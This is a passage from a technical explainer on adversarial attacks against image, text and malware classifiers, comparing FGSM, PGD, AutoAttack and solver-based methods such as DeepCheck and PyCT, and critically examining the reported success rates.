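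Combey and colleagues also found that the target network can matter as much as the attack. The original JSMA paper reported a 97% success rate on MNIST, but their run of JSMA reached only 87.34% on a network of the same general design with 99.49% clean accuracy. When they trained a second version with 98.94% clean accuracy, JSMA's success rate on the first 1,000 test images rose to 96.7%.

### AutoAttack, the current standard

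AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a 2026 paper on models that leak their training data, lists the four and says AutoAttack is popular because of its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. One version raises the cross-entropy loss. The other targets particular wrong classes using the difference of logits ratio, a loss that divides a gap between class scores by the spread among the leading scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so scaling up a network's scores doesn't weaken the attack.

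The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. Square Attack, the fourth, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It uses only the network's outputs, so it can still work if the gradients are useless.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for defended image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench for an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and 30 ImageNet models for a limit of 4/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) selected ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, whose accuracy under attack ranges from 43.21% to 70.69%.

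PGD alone can miss many adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and then attacked it with both. The network's accuracy was 69.17% on clean images, 42.99% under 10-step PGD, 42.49% under 50-step PGD, and 37.28% under AutoAttack. Thus 50-step PGD fooled the network on about 39% of the images it had classified correctly, and AutoAttack on about 46%. The 40 extra PGD steps lowered accuracy by only half a point, so AutoAttack's different losses and search methods evidently found adversarial examples that more PGD steps would not.

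The full evaluation takes so much compute that some researchers cut it down. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, which was weak against the models the paper tested, and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its reported accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that gives gradient attacks the same budget of forward and backward passes. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the smallest successful change to the input that any of them found, so success at one chosen epsilon doesn't determine an attack's rank.

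### Success rates on the same network

Chen and colleagues ran FGSM and three iterative attacks on the same networks with the same epsilon. For MNIST they attacked a six-layer convolutional network with 99.3% accuracy, using 1,000 test images that it classified correctly and an epsilon of 0.3. For ImageNet they attacked Inception-v3, using 250 validation images and an epsilon of 0.05. All the attacks were targeted, and on MNIST they drew a random target class for each image.

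| Attack | MNIST success rate | MNIST steps | ImageNet success rate | ImageNet steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 1.2% | 1 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 100% | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 4.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 3.3 | 100% | 4.8 |

The step counts are averages. An ImageNet success rate of 1.2% means that FGSM reached the target class for three images out of 250.

Chen and colleagues' own method, the Frank-Wolfe attack, gives the most informative comparison with FGSM because the two are so closely related. At each step, it uses a running average of the gradients to compute where a full FGSM step from the original image would land, then moves part of the way there. If it took one step and went the whole way, it would be FGSM. Using a few more gradients, with smaller moves between them, raised the success rate from 21.5% to 100% on MNIST and from 1.2% to 100% on ImageNet.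 The iterative attacks did have the advantage of tuned step sizes, whereas FGSM had nothing to tune once Chen and colleagues had fixed epsilon.

FGSM does much better in untargeted attacks. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked four normally trained ImageNet networks with an epsilon of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They used 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly, so the success rates don't include images that were already misclassified. FGSM succeeded on 57.9% to 79.3% of the images, depending on the network, compared with 99.4% to 100% for ten steps of I-FGSM and 97.3% to 99.8% for ten steps of PGD. On Inception-v3, FGSM succeeded on 72.2% of the images, compared with 1.2% in Chen and colleagues' study. The two studies used different images and epsilons, but those differences are unlikely to account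 for most of the gap.

Combey and colleagues compared untargeted FGSM with an untargeted version of JSMA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). JSMA succeeded on every image, while FGSM succeeded on 93.2% of MNIST images, 88.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.5% of GTSRB images.

The attacks behind these rates were run under different limits. Combey and colleagues removed the cap on how many features JSMA could change, and for FGSM they tried several epsilons and kept the best result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best epsilon was 0.05 on CIFAR-10, 0.75 on MNIST and 0.9 on the traffic signs. An epsilon of 0.75 can make a white background pixel darker than the ink beside it, so a person might no longer recognise the digit, and some of the counted successes may not be adversarial examples. JSMA changed far fewer pixels but could push each one to its maximum value. Combey and colleagues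 write that JSMA also had smaller L2 changes, which is true for MNIST and the traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 they report 2.93 for JSMA and 2.74 for FGSM.

### Why FGSM does better without a target

An untargeted attack succeeds once any wrong class scores higher than the correct one. In the earlier example of a handwritten 3, the scores were 2.0 for "3", 1.0 for "8" and 0.1 for "5". An untargeted attack only has to close the gap of 1.0 between "3" and "8", while an attack targeting "5" has to close a gap of 1.9 and also raise "5" above "8". A random target on ImageNet is one of 999 wrong classes, most of which start with scores far below that of the correct class.

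The gradient also gives a single targeted step too little information. For a target class t, the gradient of the logarithm of its probability is

(1 − pₜ) × gradient of t's score − the sum, over every other class k, of pₖ × gradient of k's score

where p is the probability that the network gives to a class. Suppose the network gives the correct class 99.9%. All the remaining classes together have a weight of at most 0.1% in the sum, so the step raises the target's score, lowers the correct class's score and practically ignores everything else. A third class may then rise above both. FGSM has already used all of epsilon by this point. PGD computes a new gradient, in which the third class now has a high probability and therefore a large weight, and its next step pushes that class down. In an untargeted attack, the third class would simply have counted as a success.

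In Chen and colleagues' study, PGD reached the random target for every image, so a targeted adversarial example existed within epsilon of each one. FGSM succeeded only 1.2% of the time because it takes a single step, so its success rate is a poor measure of the network's robustness.

### Transfer to other models

An adversarial example made on one network often fools another. An attacker who can't see inside a model can therefore mount a black-box attack on it by using white-box methods on a substitute and hoping that the result transfers.

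Yin and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of their four networks and tried them on the other three, as well as on three more networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). These are the success rates for examples made on Inception-v3:

| Attack | Inception-v3 itself | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
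| FGSM | 72.2% | 32.1% | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 27.5% | 20.9% | 1.8% |
| PGD | 99.8% | 18.9% | 14.4% | 3.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 6.5% |

FGSM transferred better than PGD in all 24 pairings of a source network with a different target network, and better than I-FGSM in 21. Yin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the repeated steps of PGD and I-FGSM exploit details of the source network that other networks don't share.

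Part of FGSM's advantage may come from making larger changes. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full epsilon. I-FGSM, with ten steps of a tenth of epsilon each, moves a pixel that far only if the gradient for that pixel keeps the same sign at every step.

MI-FGSM, which takes ten steps, transferred better than FGSM in all 24 pairings, so an attack doesn't need to be single-step to transfer well. An attacker who wants transferable examples and can compute ten gradients has little reason to use FGSM.

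A recent study of malware detection also found better transfer from FGSM than from PGD, but its evidence is weaker. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. A forest has no useful gradient, so they trained a small neural network to reproduce its outputs, made adversarial examples on the network and tried them on the forest. FGSM had the higher rate at all eight epsilons, and its peak was 52.89%, compared with 45.19% for PGD.

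These rates count every misclassified file, including files that the forest got wrong before the attack. The forest's clean accuracy was 88.2%. At an epsilon of 0.15, where FGSM was most successful, accuracy fell to 47.1% under FGSM and 56.3% under PGD, which corresponds to success rates of about 47% and 36% on files the forest had originally classified correctly. FGSM still succeeded more often, but PGD's changes were on average 21.4% smaller by L2 norm.

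Alevcan and colleagues also blame overfitting to the substitute network, but their figures don't support this. They report a transfer score, which is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the substitute. Dividing the success rate on the forest by this score gives a success rate of about 66% on the substitute for both attacks at every epsilon. If PGD had fitted the substitute more closely, it should have fooled the substitute more often. They also write that success on the substitute rises with epsilon, which doesn't match the constant rate. The attacks changed numerical features without turning them back into working programs, so Alevcan and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound.

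### Training on FGSM examples

FGSM's speed made it practical to train networks on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version. They generated new FGSM examples throughout training so that the attacks always targeted the network's current weights. With L-BFGS, each new set of examples would have required a full optimisation for every image.

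Adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate on MNIST images attacked with FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The direction of the changes to the training images mattered, since the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random changes of the same size still had error rates of at least 86.2% under FGSM. Adversarial training also helped on clean images, where a larger network averaged an error rate of 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% without it.

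The fall to 17.9% shows that the network learned to resist FGSM, but not that it resisted other attacks with the same epsilon. Later research found several ways in which a network can learn to resist FGSM without resisting those other attacks.

### When a low FGSM success rate misleads

Training a network on FGSM examples can cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change during training, so the network can learn to read the label from the pattern of plus and minus epsilon instead of from the picture. A network with this fault is more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described the effect in 2016, after training ImageNet classifiers on FGSM examples, and recommended computing the change from the network's own prediction instead of the correct label.

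Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't point towards nearby adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. Extreme confidence can cause this, because once the correct class is far ahead, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still work with a small gradient, but a computer eventually rounds the gradient to zero. The sign is then also zero, and FGSM returns the original image. Its success rate would be 0% even though the network has no real defence.

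Experimenters can find signs of gradient masking by comparing several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that PGD with 100 steps beats both PGD with 20 steps and FGSM, and that white-box attacks beat the black-box Square Attack. A reversal of either order suggests that the gradients are misleading. The automated tests in *Auto-ART* also set a threshold of 0.15 for the gap between white-box and black-box results.

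The 2014 results contain a small reversal of this kind. The adversarially trained maxout network had an error rate of 19.6% on FGSM examples made on the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% on examples made on the trained network itself. The difference is too small to prove gradient masking, but in 2017 Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageNet networks trained on single-step examples. They proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples made on other networks so that a network can't resist the training attacks just by masking its own gradients. The three adversarially trained networks in Yin and colleagues' study were trained with this method.

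In catastrophic overfitting, a network undergoing single-step adversarial training suddenly loses almost all its resistance to PGD, while its resistance to FGSM stays the same or improves. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at an epsilon of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in each of three runs.

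Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, so PGD's success rate rose from about 40% to about 86%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions (1 means identical) fell from 0.82 before the collapse to 0.00 after it, so FGSM was then pushing images in a direction unrelated to the one that would fool the network.

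A weak iterative attack also failed to reveal the collapse. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255 each, the network's measured accuracy rose to 86%. Those three steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the full epsilon. An experimenter who replaced FGSM with this attack as a precaution would have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Pan proposes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training never corrects them. Moving in a straight line from an average of earlier weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Images with the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse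 to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a hidden trigger pattern. In this comparison, the trigger is the FGSM change itself, which makes the collapse resemble label leaking.

An earlier warning sign may be that the attack step lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that these abnormal examples appear before the collapse. An experimenter can check for them with almost no extra computation, since training already computes the loss on the attacked images.

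### Single-step training in 2026

Many methods now try to keep the speed of FGSM training without the collapse. *SORA* (2026) credits Wong and colleagues with showing in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point near the image can prevent it. Later methods use wider noise, adjust the step size or penalise the network for responding differently to clean and attacked images. Pan and Yao compared more than twenty of them on the same ResNet-18, with three runs each and no extra training data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

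| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM (wider random noise) | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 minutes |
| LIET (removes label information) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT (penalises inconsistent outputs) | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
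| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM looks better here than it would in ordinary use because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that scored highest against ten-step PGD on held-out images, so they could select one from before the collapse. A developer who watched only the FGSM results might keep a network with almost no resistance to PGD.

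Random starts also gave less consistent results than LIET. Across runs, accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 5.33 points with random starts and 0.15 with LIET.

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or beat PGD training, but the comparison depends on which PGD result they use. They write that all the methods used weight averaging, which smooths the network's weights over the course of training, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. LIET and NuAT easily beat PGD training without averaging but fall slightly short of PGD training with it, while taking well under half the training time.

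Pan's later method closes most of the remaining gap. It tests the network against ten-step PGD after every epoch and, if accuracy drops sharply, resets the weights to their running average. None of the runs with this check collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10. The training examples still come from a single gradient step, but the method relies on a multi-step attack to detect failures that FGSM doesn't reveal.

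## Finding adversarial examples with a solver while the activation pattern stays fixed

Gradient attacks estimate which way to move an input, whereas a solver can determine exactly which inputs a ReLU network misclassifies, provided that the activation pattern doesn't change. While every unit stays on or off as it was for the original input, each class score is a weighted sum of the features, so the solver only has to satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Fixing the pattern can exclude many adversarial examples, and reported success rates vary widely. In the first test of DeepCheck, a tool from 2019, changing one pixel was enough to get each of the ten images misclassified. In a later test, its one-pixel success rate was 0.7%.

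### Why the network becomes linear

The ReLU function is linear except where a unit switches on or off. While no unit switches, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the class scores are weighted sums of the original features plus constants.

Take a network with two features, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU units and two classes, A and B:

- unit 1 = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- unit 2 = ReLU(2x₂ − x₁ − 0.5)
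- score of A = unit 1
- score of B = 2 × unit 2 + 0.3

Suppose x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4. The sum inside unit 1 is 0.8, so the unit is on. The sum inside unit 2 is −0.3, so it is off. A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.3, and the network correctly answers A. An attacker who wants the answer B without switching either unit has to satisfy three inequalities:

- 2x₁ − x₂ > 0, which keeps unit 1 on
- 2x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 ≤ 0, which keeps unit 2 off
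- 2x₁ − x₂ < 0.3, which makes B score higher than A

If the attacker may change only x₁, any value from 0.3 up to just below 0.35 satisfies all three constraints. At 0.34, for example, A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.30.

If only x₂ can change, the inequalities have no solution. With unit 2 off, B outscores A only when x₂ is above 0.9, but unit 2 stays off only up to 0.55. An adversarial example still exists, since setting x₂ to 0.65 switches unit 2 on, which raises B's score to 0.70 while A's falls to 0.55. When the solver finds no solution, it has ruled out adversarial examples only among inputs that share the original activation pattern.

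The same method applies to a larger network, with one inequality per ReLU unit to preserve the activation pattern. In a ten-class network, nine more inequalities ensure that the target class scores higher than every other class. An untargeted attack can repeat the search for each wrong class.

Both linear-programming solvers and SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers can handle these inequalities. A linear-programming solver finds values that satisfy them all while minimising some linear quantity, such as the largest change to any feature. An SMT solver also accepts conditions that use "or" and "not", and either returns values that work or reports that there are none. With a fixed activation pattern, the conditions are joined only by "and", so linear programming is enough.

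### The nearest adversarial example with the same pattern

Bastani and colleagues used this approach in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) to estimate a network's robustness. They defined robustness at an input as the L-infinity distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. An exact description of the network must allow each ReLU unit to be either on or off. They found this problem intractable in general, so they fixed each unit in the state it had at the original input. They then used a linear program to minimise the largest change to any pixel. To save time, they searched only for adversarial examples labelled as the class with the second-highest score at the original input.

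They justified the restriction with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that linearity causes adversarial examples. If it does, the region where the network is exactly linear is a sensible place to look for them.

Keeping the activation pattern fixed can exclude the nearest adversarial example. In the two-unit example, if both features may change, the linear program finds that the nearest adversarial example with the same pattern is about 0.233 away. The true nearest one is about 0.122 away, but reaching it switches unit 2 on. An FGSM step of 0.15 would flip the label, because FGSM does not have to preserve the pattern.

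The linear program can therefore overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example but can't underestimate it, because each solution is an input that the network labels differently. The same is true of box-constrained L-BFGS, which Bastani and colleagues used as their baseline, so when both methods succeed on an image, the smaller change is the better estimate. They report that linear programming was substantially more accurate on a convolutional network for MNIST.

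Bastani and colleagues also retrained the network on each method's adversarial examples. The network retrained on L-BFGS examples appeared more robust when measured with L-BFGS, but not when measured with the linear program. The network retrained on the linear program's examples was more robust by both measures. This kind of discrepancy is why they criticised Goodfellow and colleagues for measuring improvement with the same attack used in training.

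Bastani and colleagues' "adversarial frequency" is close to a success rate. It is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within epsilon, which they set to 20 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They use the distance found by the linear program in place of the true distance, so their estimate can be too low. Unlike a success rate, adversarial frequency also includes inputs that the network misclassified before any perturbation.

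The program could change the whole image, whereas an SMT search had been limited to a few pixels. It also scaled to a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, partly because solving it iteratively was about ten times faster.

### DeepCheck: solving for one or two pixels

In 2019, Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues described DeepCheck in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*. DeepCheck adapts symbolic execution, a software-testing technique that runs a program with symbols in place of some input values. At each "if" statement, the technique records the condition for the branch taken. Together, these conditions describe every input that follows the same path through the program, and a solver can find one such input.

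Gopinath and colleagues rewrote a ReLU network as a program with an "if" statement for each unit. Each path through this program corresponds to one activation pattern. DeepCheck keeps the path of the original image, adds the conditions for another class to score highest, and uses a solver to find new pixel values that satisfy all of these constraints.

Solving for even one unknown pixel can be hard for an SMT solver, so DeepCheck first ranks the pixels and then solves for only one or two. The ranking uses each pixel's coefficient in the score of the predicted class. This coefficient is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path from the pixel to that score, using only paths whose units are all on, and adding the products. It is the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel, so backpropagation would give the same number.

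Gopinath and colleagues compared three ways to rank pixels: by the coefficient's absolute value, by its signed value, and by the coefficient times the pixel's current value. In the two-unit example, the coefficients for A's score are 2 and −1, and multiplying them by the feature values gives 1.2 and −0.4. All three rankings put x₁ first, and x₁ is the feature that can change the label without switching a unit.

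FGSM uses a closely related gradient to change every pixel at once. DeepCheck uses the coefficients to choose a pixel, and the solver then computes how far to change it. Because that pixel's value is the only unknown, each inequality becomes an upper or lower bound on it, so the solver searches for a number inside an interval.

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on a small MNIST network with four layers of ten units and 92% accuracy. They chose ten images, one of each digit, and tried all 784 pixels in each. They then repeated the search, taking the pixels in order of importance. For two-pixel attacks they tried only the 741 pairs from the 39 highest-ranked pixels, since a full search would have required about 307,000 pairs per image.

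| Digit | Pixels that work alone | Tries to find the first, scanning from top left | Tries to find the first, by coefficient × value | Pairs that work, out of 741 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 1 | 548 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 6 | 198 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 19 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 21 | 93 |
| 4 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 260 |
| 5 | 36 | 103 | 1 | 463 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 2 | 287 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 1 | 651 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 19 | 111 |
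| 9 | 3 | 240 | 13 | 171 |

Every image had at least one pixel that could change the label by itself, and there were 126 such pixels in total. Scanning from the top left took an average of 286 tries to find the first. Ranking pixels by coefficient times value reduced the average to 8.4 tries, while ranking them by absolute coefficient reduced it to 76.6. Background pixels in MNIST images are black and have a value of zero, so multiplying by the value keeps them from ranking above pixels in the digit that support the predicted class.

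About 38% of the tested pixel pairs worked. Many succeeded only because they included a pixel that worked alone, but 819 of the successful pairs contained no such pixel.

Gopinath and colleagues were surprised to find adversarial examples with the same activation pattern as the original image. Other testing tools of the time searched for inputs that activated new units, so they could miss these examples. The researchers suggest retraining a network on such examples to repair its behaviour along a particular path.

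A failed search proves the network robust to changes in the chosen pixels only when those changes preserve the activation pattern. Gopinath and colleagues describe it as proof of robustness to changes in those pixels without this limit, which is too strong, as the x₂ example shows. The proof also depends on a reliable solver. They mainly used Z3, an SMT solver, and warn that linear-programming solvers can return unsound results because of numerical overflow.

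### The comparison with FGSM on one image

Gopinath and colleagues compared DeepCheck with FGSM on the same network, but only for the image of a 3. FGSM changed almost every pixel of the digit, while DeepCheck turned one pixel black and the network classified the image as an 8. The FGSM image also had a very different activation pattern from that of the original.

The DeepCheck paper gives no epsilon for FGSM and no success rate for either method over a set of images. The number of pixels each attack changes reflects its limit, which is on the L-infinity norm for FGSM and the L0 norm for DeepCheck. The comparison uses one image on which both attacks worked, so it can't show which succeeds more often.

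### Changing words in a review

Gopinath and colleagues also used DeepCheck on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network had 76% accuracy and read 30 words at a time, each represented by 30 numbers. DeepCheck ranked the words by importance, let the solver change all the numbers representing the top-ranked words, and replaced each changed set of numbers with the nearest real word. It then ran the network again, since the replacement could undo the attack.

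In one negative review, changing "irritating" to "stupid" and "this" to "mode" made the network classify it as positive. Across eleven reviews, attacks on the highest-ranked words changed an average of 6.7 words, compared with 14.4 for attacks on randomly chosen words. The attacks on ranked words changed fewer words in seven of the eleven reviews.

These results don't give a success rate because Gopinath and colleagues list only attacks that still worked after the words were replaced. The network had also misclassified three of the eleven reviews before any change. One attack replaced 17 of the 30 words, so the review's meaning may well have changed.

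### Why a later test found a success rate of 0.7%

A method published in 2022 changes two parts of DeepCheck. It lets units switch on or off, and it uses a heuristic solver, which searches by rules of thumb instead of checking every possibility. Its developers compared it with DeepCheck in untargeted attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and images of handwritten letters. These are the average success rates:

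| Method | One pixel | Several pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCheck | 0.7% | At most 16.9% with Z3, at most 26.8% with SMTInterpol |
| The 2022 method | 54.3% | At most 98.7% |

The new solver took about 0.4 seconds per attack, and DeepCheck usually took much longer. The improvement may come partly from the solver and partly from letting units switch, but these averages do not separate the two effects.

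The results for Z3 and SMTInterpol suggest that the choice of solver affects the success rate. Both are SMT solvers, and whether a set of inequalities has a solution doesn't depend on the solver. If both received the same problems, the gap between 16.9% and 26.8% must come from searches that at least one of them failed to finish. Some of DeepCheck's failures would then be cases where a solution existed under the fixed activation pattern but the solver didn't find it. A heuristic solver has its own drawback, because its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists.

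DeepCheck's one-pixel success rate of 0.7% still looks incompatible with its success on all ten of Gopinath and colleagues' images. At that rate, ten successes out of ten would be practically impossible, so the two tests must have differed in some important way.

One possible difference is the number of pixels tried. Gopinath and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any of its 784 pixels worked, but only 126 of their 7,840 attempts (1.6%) succeeded. Trying one random pixel per image would have had a success rate close to that. Even with their best ranking, trying only the top-ranked pixel would have succeeded on four images out of ten.

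Network size also affects how easily the solver can find an adversarial example. If the last of the four layers holds the class scores, Gopinath and colleagues' network had only 30 ReLU units, so at most 30 inequalities limited how far the chosen pixel could change while the activation pattern stayed fixed. More units usually place more bounds on the pixel, which leaves a narrower interval in which to find a wrong label. The network's 92% accuracy is also low for MNIST, and a less accurate network may have smaller margins to overcome.

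The allowed pixel values could also matter. The constraints that Gopinath and colleagues print preserve the activation pattern and change the label, but they do not limit a pixel to the range from black to white. A solver using them could accept a value that no image file can store. Adding the missing bounds can only remove solutions, so the number of attackable pixels would stay the same or fall.

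The simplest explanation is the number of pixels tried, which alone could lower the success rate from ten out of ten to about 1%. None of the 2022 figures is a comparison with FGSM.

### Changing the pattern one unit at a time

Concolic testing also uses a solver, but it can search outside the original activation pattern. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The tester runs a program on an actual input, records the conditions at its branches, reverses one of them and asks a solver for an input that satisfies the new set. The tester then runs the program on that input and repeats the process.

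*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepConcolic, which does this for neural networks. The tool is mainly meant to achieve coverage, by generating a set of test inputs that exercises as much of the network as possible. Under the simplest coverage measure, every hidden unit must be active for at least one input in the set.

DeepConcolic looks for a unit that no test has activated and the existing test that comes closest to activating it. Its linear program keeps all units in earlier layers on or off as they were for that test, requires the chosen unit to switch on, and leaves later layers free. It finds the input closest to the existing test that satisfies these conditions. The tool checks whether the label has changed only after finding this input.

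An input can therefore improve coverage without being an adversarial example. In the two-unit network, the smallest change that switches on unit 2 lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.1 each. A then scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3, so the label is still A. The label changes only when both features move by more than 0.122.

Sun and colleagues reported that their tool, DeepConcolic, reached 97.6% neuron coverage on MNIST with an L-infinity distance. DeepXplore, an earlier tool that compares several networks, covered 81% to 83% but finished in seconds. DeepConcolic also found adversarial examples that changed pixels by only 1/255, and others that changed a single pixel. Sun and colleagues also reported percentages of adversarial examples, up to 13.93%, but they did not define the denominator, so these percentages can't be directly compared with FGSM's success rates.

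### PyCT: following the branches of a Python program

*Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) extends PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, to several kinds of neural network. PyCT selects some features and attaches a formula to each, alongside its ordinary value. As the network runs, PyCT records the conditions at each branch, reverses them one at a time and solves for new feature values. It stops when the network's answer changes.

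PyCT asks the solver to reverse a unit's condition without also requiring another class to win, as DeepCheck does. Suppose PyCT may change only x₂ in the two-unit network. Reversing the condition for unit 2 requires x₂ to be at least 0.55. If the solver returns 0.6, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5, so PyCT has to keep searching, even though 0.65 would have changed the label. Reversing the condition for unit 1 instead requires x₂ to be above 1.2, which changes the label but would be invalid on a scale from 0 to 1.

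PyCT's published algorithm checks only the label, not the size of the change. In a worked example by Yu and colleagues, the solver changes a feature from −0.8 to −10.28. PyCT's success rate for 32 changed pixels therefore can't be compared with FGSM's success rate at a stated epsilon.

Yu and colleagues attacked four MNIST networks using the first 100 test images. They began with one pixel and tried more only if the attack failed. Each attempt could take half an hour for the image networks (which use convolutional layers) and an hour for the two recurrent networks, which read an image row by row. These are the cumulative success rates:

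| Largest number of pixels tried | Smaller image network (678 parameters) | Larger image network (2,418 parameters) | Simple recurrent network | LSTM (a recurrent network with memory cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| 8 | 25% | 18% | 27% | 28% |
| 16 | 33% | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| 32 | 53% | 73% | 62% | 60% |

Any change to the network's original classification counts as a success, so the rates may include images the network had already misclassified. This should have little effect, because all four networks were at least 96% accurate.

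A fifth network classified 20 days of share prices as a signal to buy, sell or do nothing, with 88% accuracy. Changing one price altered its output in 83.5% of 502 cases, and changing up to four altered it in 97.0%. Some of the new outputs may be correct, because Yu and colleagues had labelled the data with a simple rule: sell after three consecutive rises and buy after three consecutive falls. Changing a price can create or break such a run, and so change the correct label.

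### Which features and which branches to try

The choice of features had a surprisingly large effect. Yu and colleagues compared random selection with DeepSHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to the network's output. They also varied the order in which PyCT solved constraints. "Oldest first" starts with branches near the input, and "newest first" follows the most recently discovered branches.

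| Network | DeepSHAP, oldest first | DeepSHAP, newest first | Random, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller image network | 53% | 87% | 6% |
| Larger image network | 73% | 59% | 3% |
| Simple recurrent network | 62% | 9% | 12% |
| LSTM | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Share-price network | 97.0% | 87.5% | 60.8% |

Yu and colleagues recommend trying the newest branches first for image networks if success matters more than speed. Their results support this only for the smaller image network. On the larger one, trying the oldest branches first did better within the half-hour limit, although they suspect that newest-first would overtake it with more time. Successful attacks were faster on average with the oldest-first order on all five networks.

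On the four MNIST networks, solving one set of constraints took an average of 0.06 to 1.16 seconds, and the average rose with the number of selected pixels. An attack could still take many minutes, because PyCT might have to solve many sets and run the network again after each solution.

Those repeated runs were the main obstacle on a larger network that classified IMDb film reviews and had 53,301 parameters and 16,000 input values. PyCT's success rate on it was 0% with a one-hour limit. PyCT replaces the usual fast matrix calculations with slower Python loops so that it can track formulas through the network. A longer test also produced no successful attacks. In that test, one run took an average of 15 minutes with one selected value and nearly six hours with ten. With 100 selected values, PyCT did not complete a run within 12 hours for any of seven reviews.

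### PyCT and DeepConcolic on the same images

Yu and colleagues also ran PyCT and DeepConcolic on the same 1,000 MNIST images. DeepConcolic had ten minutes per image, while PyCT had ten minutes for each number of pixels, so PyCT could spend up to 50 minutes on an image if it kept failing to find an adversarial example.

| Tool | Maximum time per image | Smaller image network | Larger image network |
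|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, all pixels | 10 minutes | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| PyCT, 1 pixel | 10 minutes | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| PyCT, up to 4 pixels | 20 minutes | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| PyCT, up to 8 pixels | 30 minutes | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| PyCT, up to 16 pixels | 40 minutes | 44.7% | 17.4% |
| PyCT, up to 32 pixels | 50 minutes | 71.1% | 18.0% |

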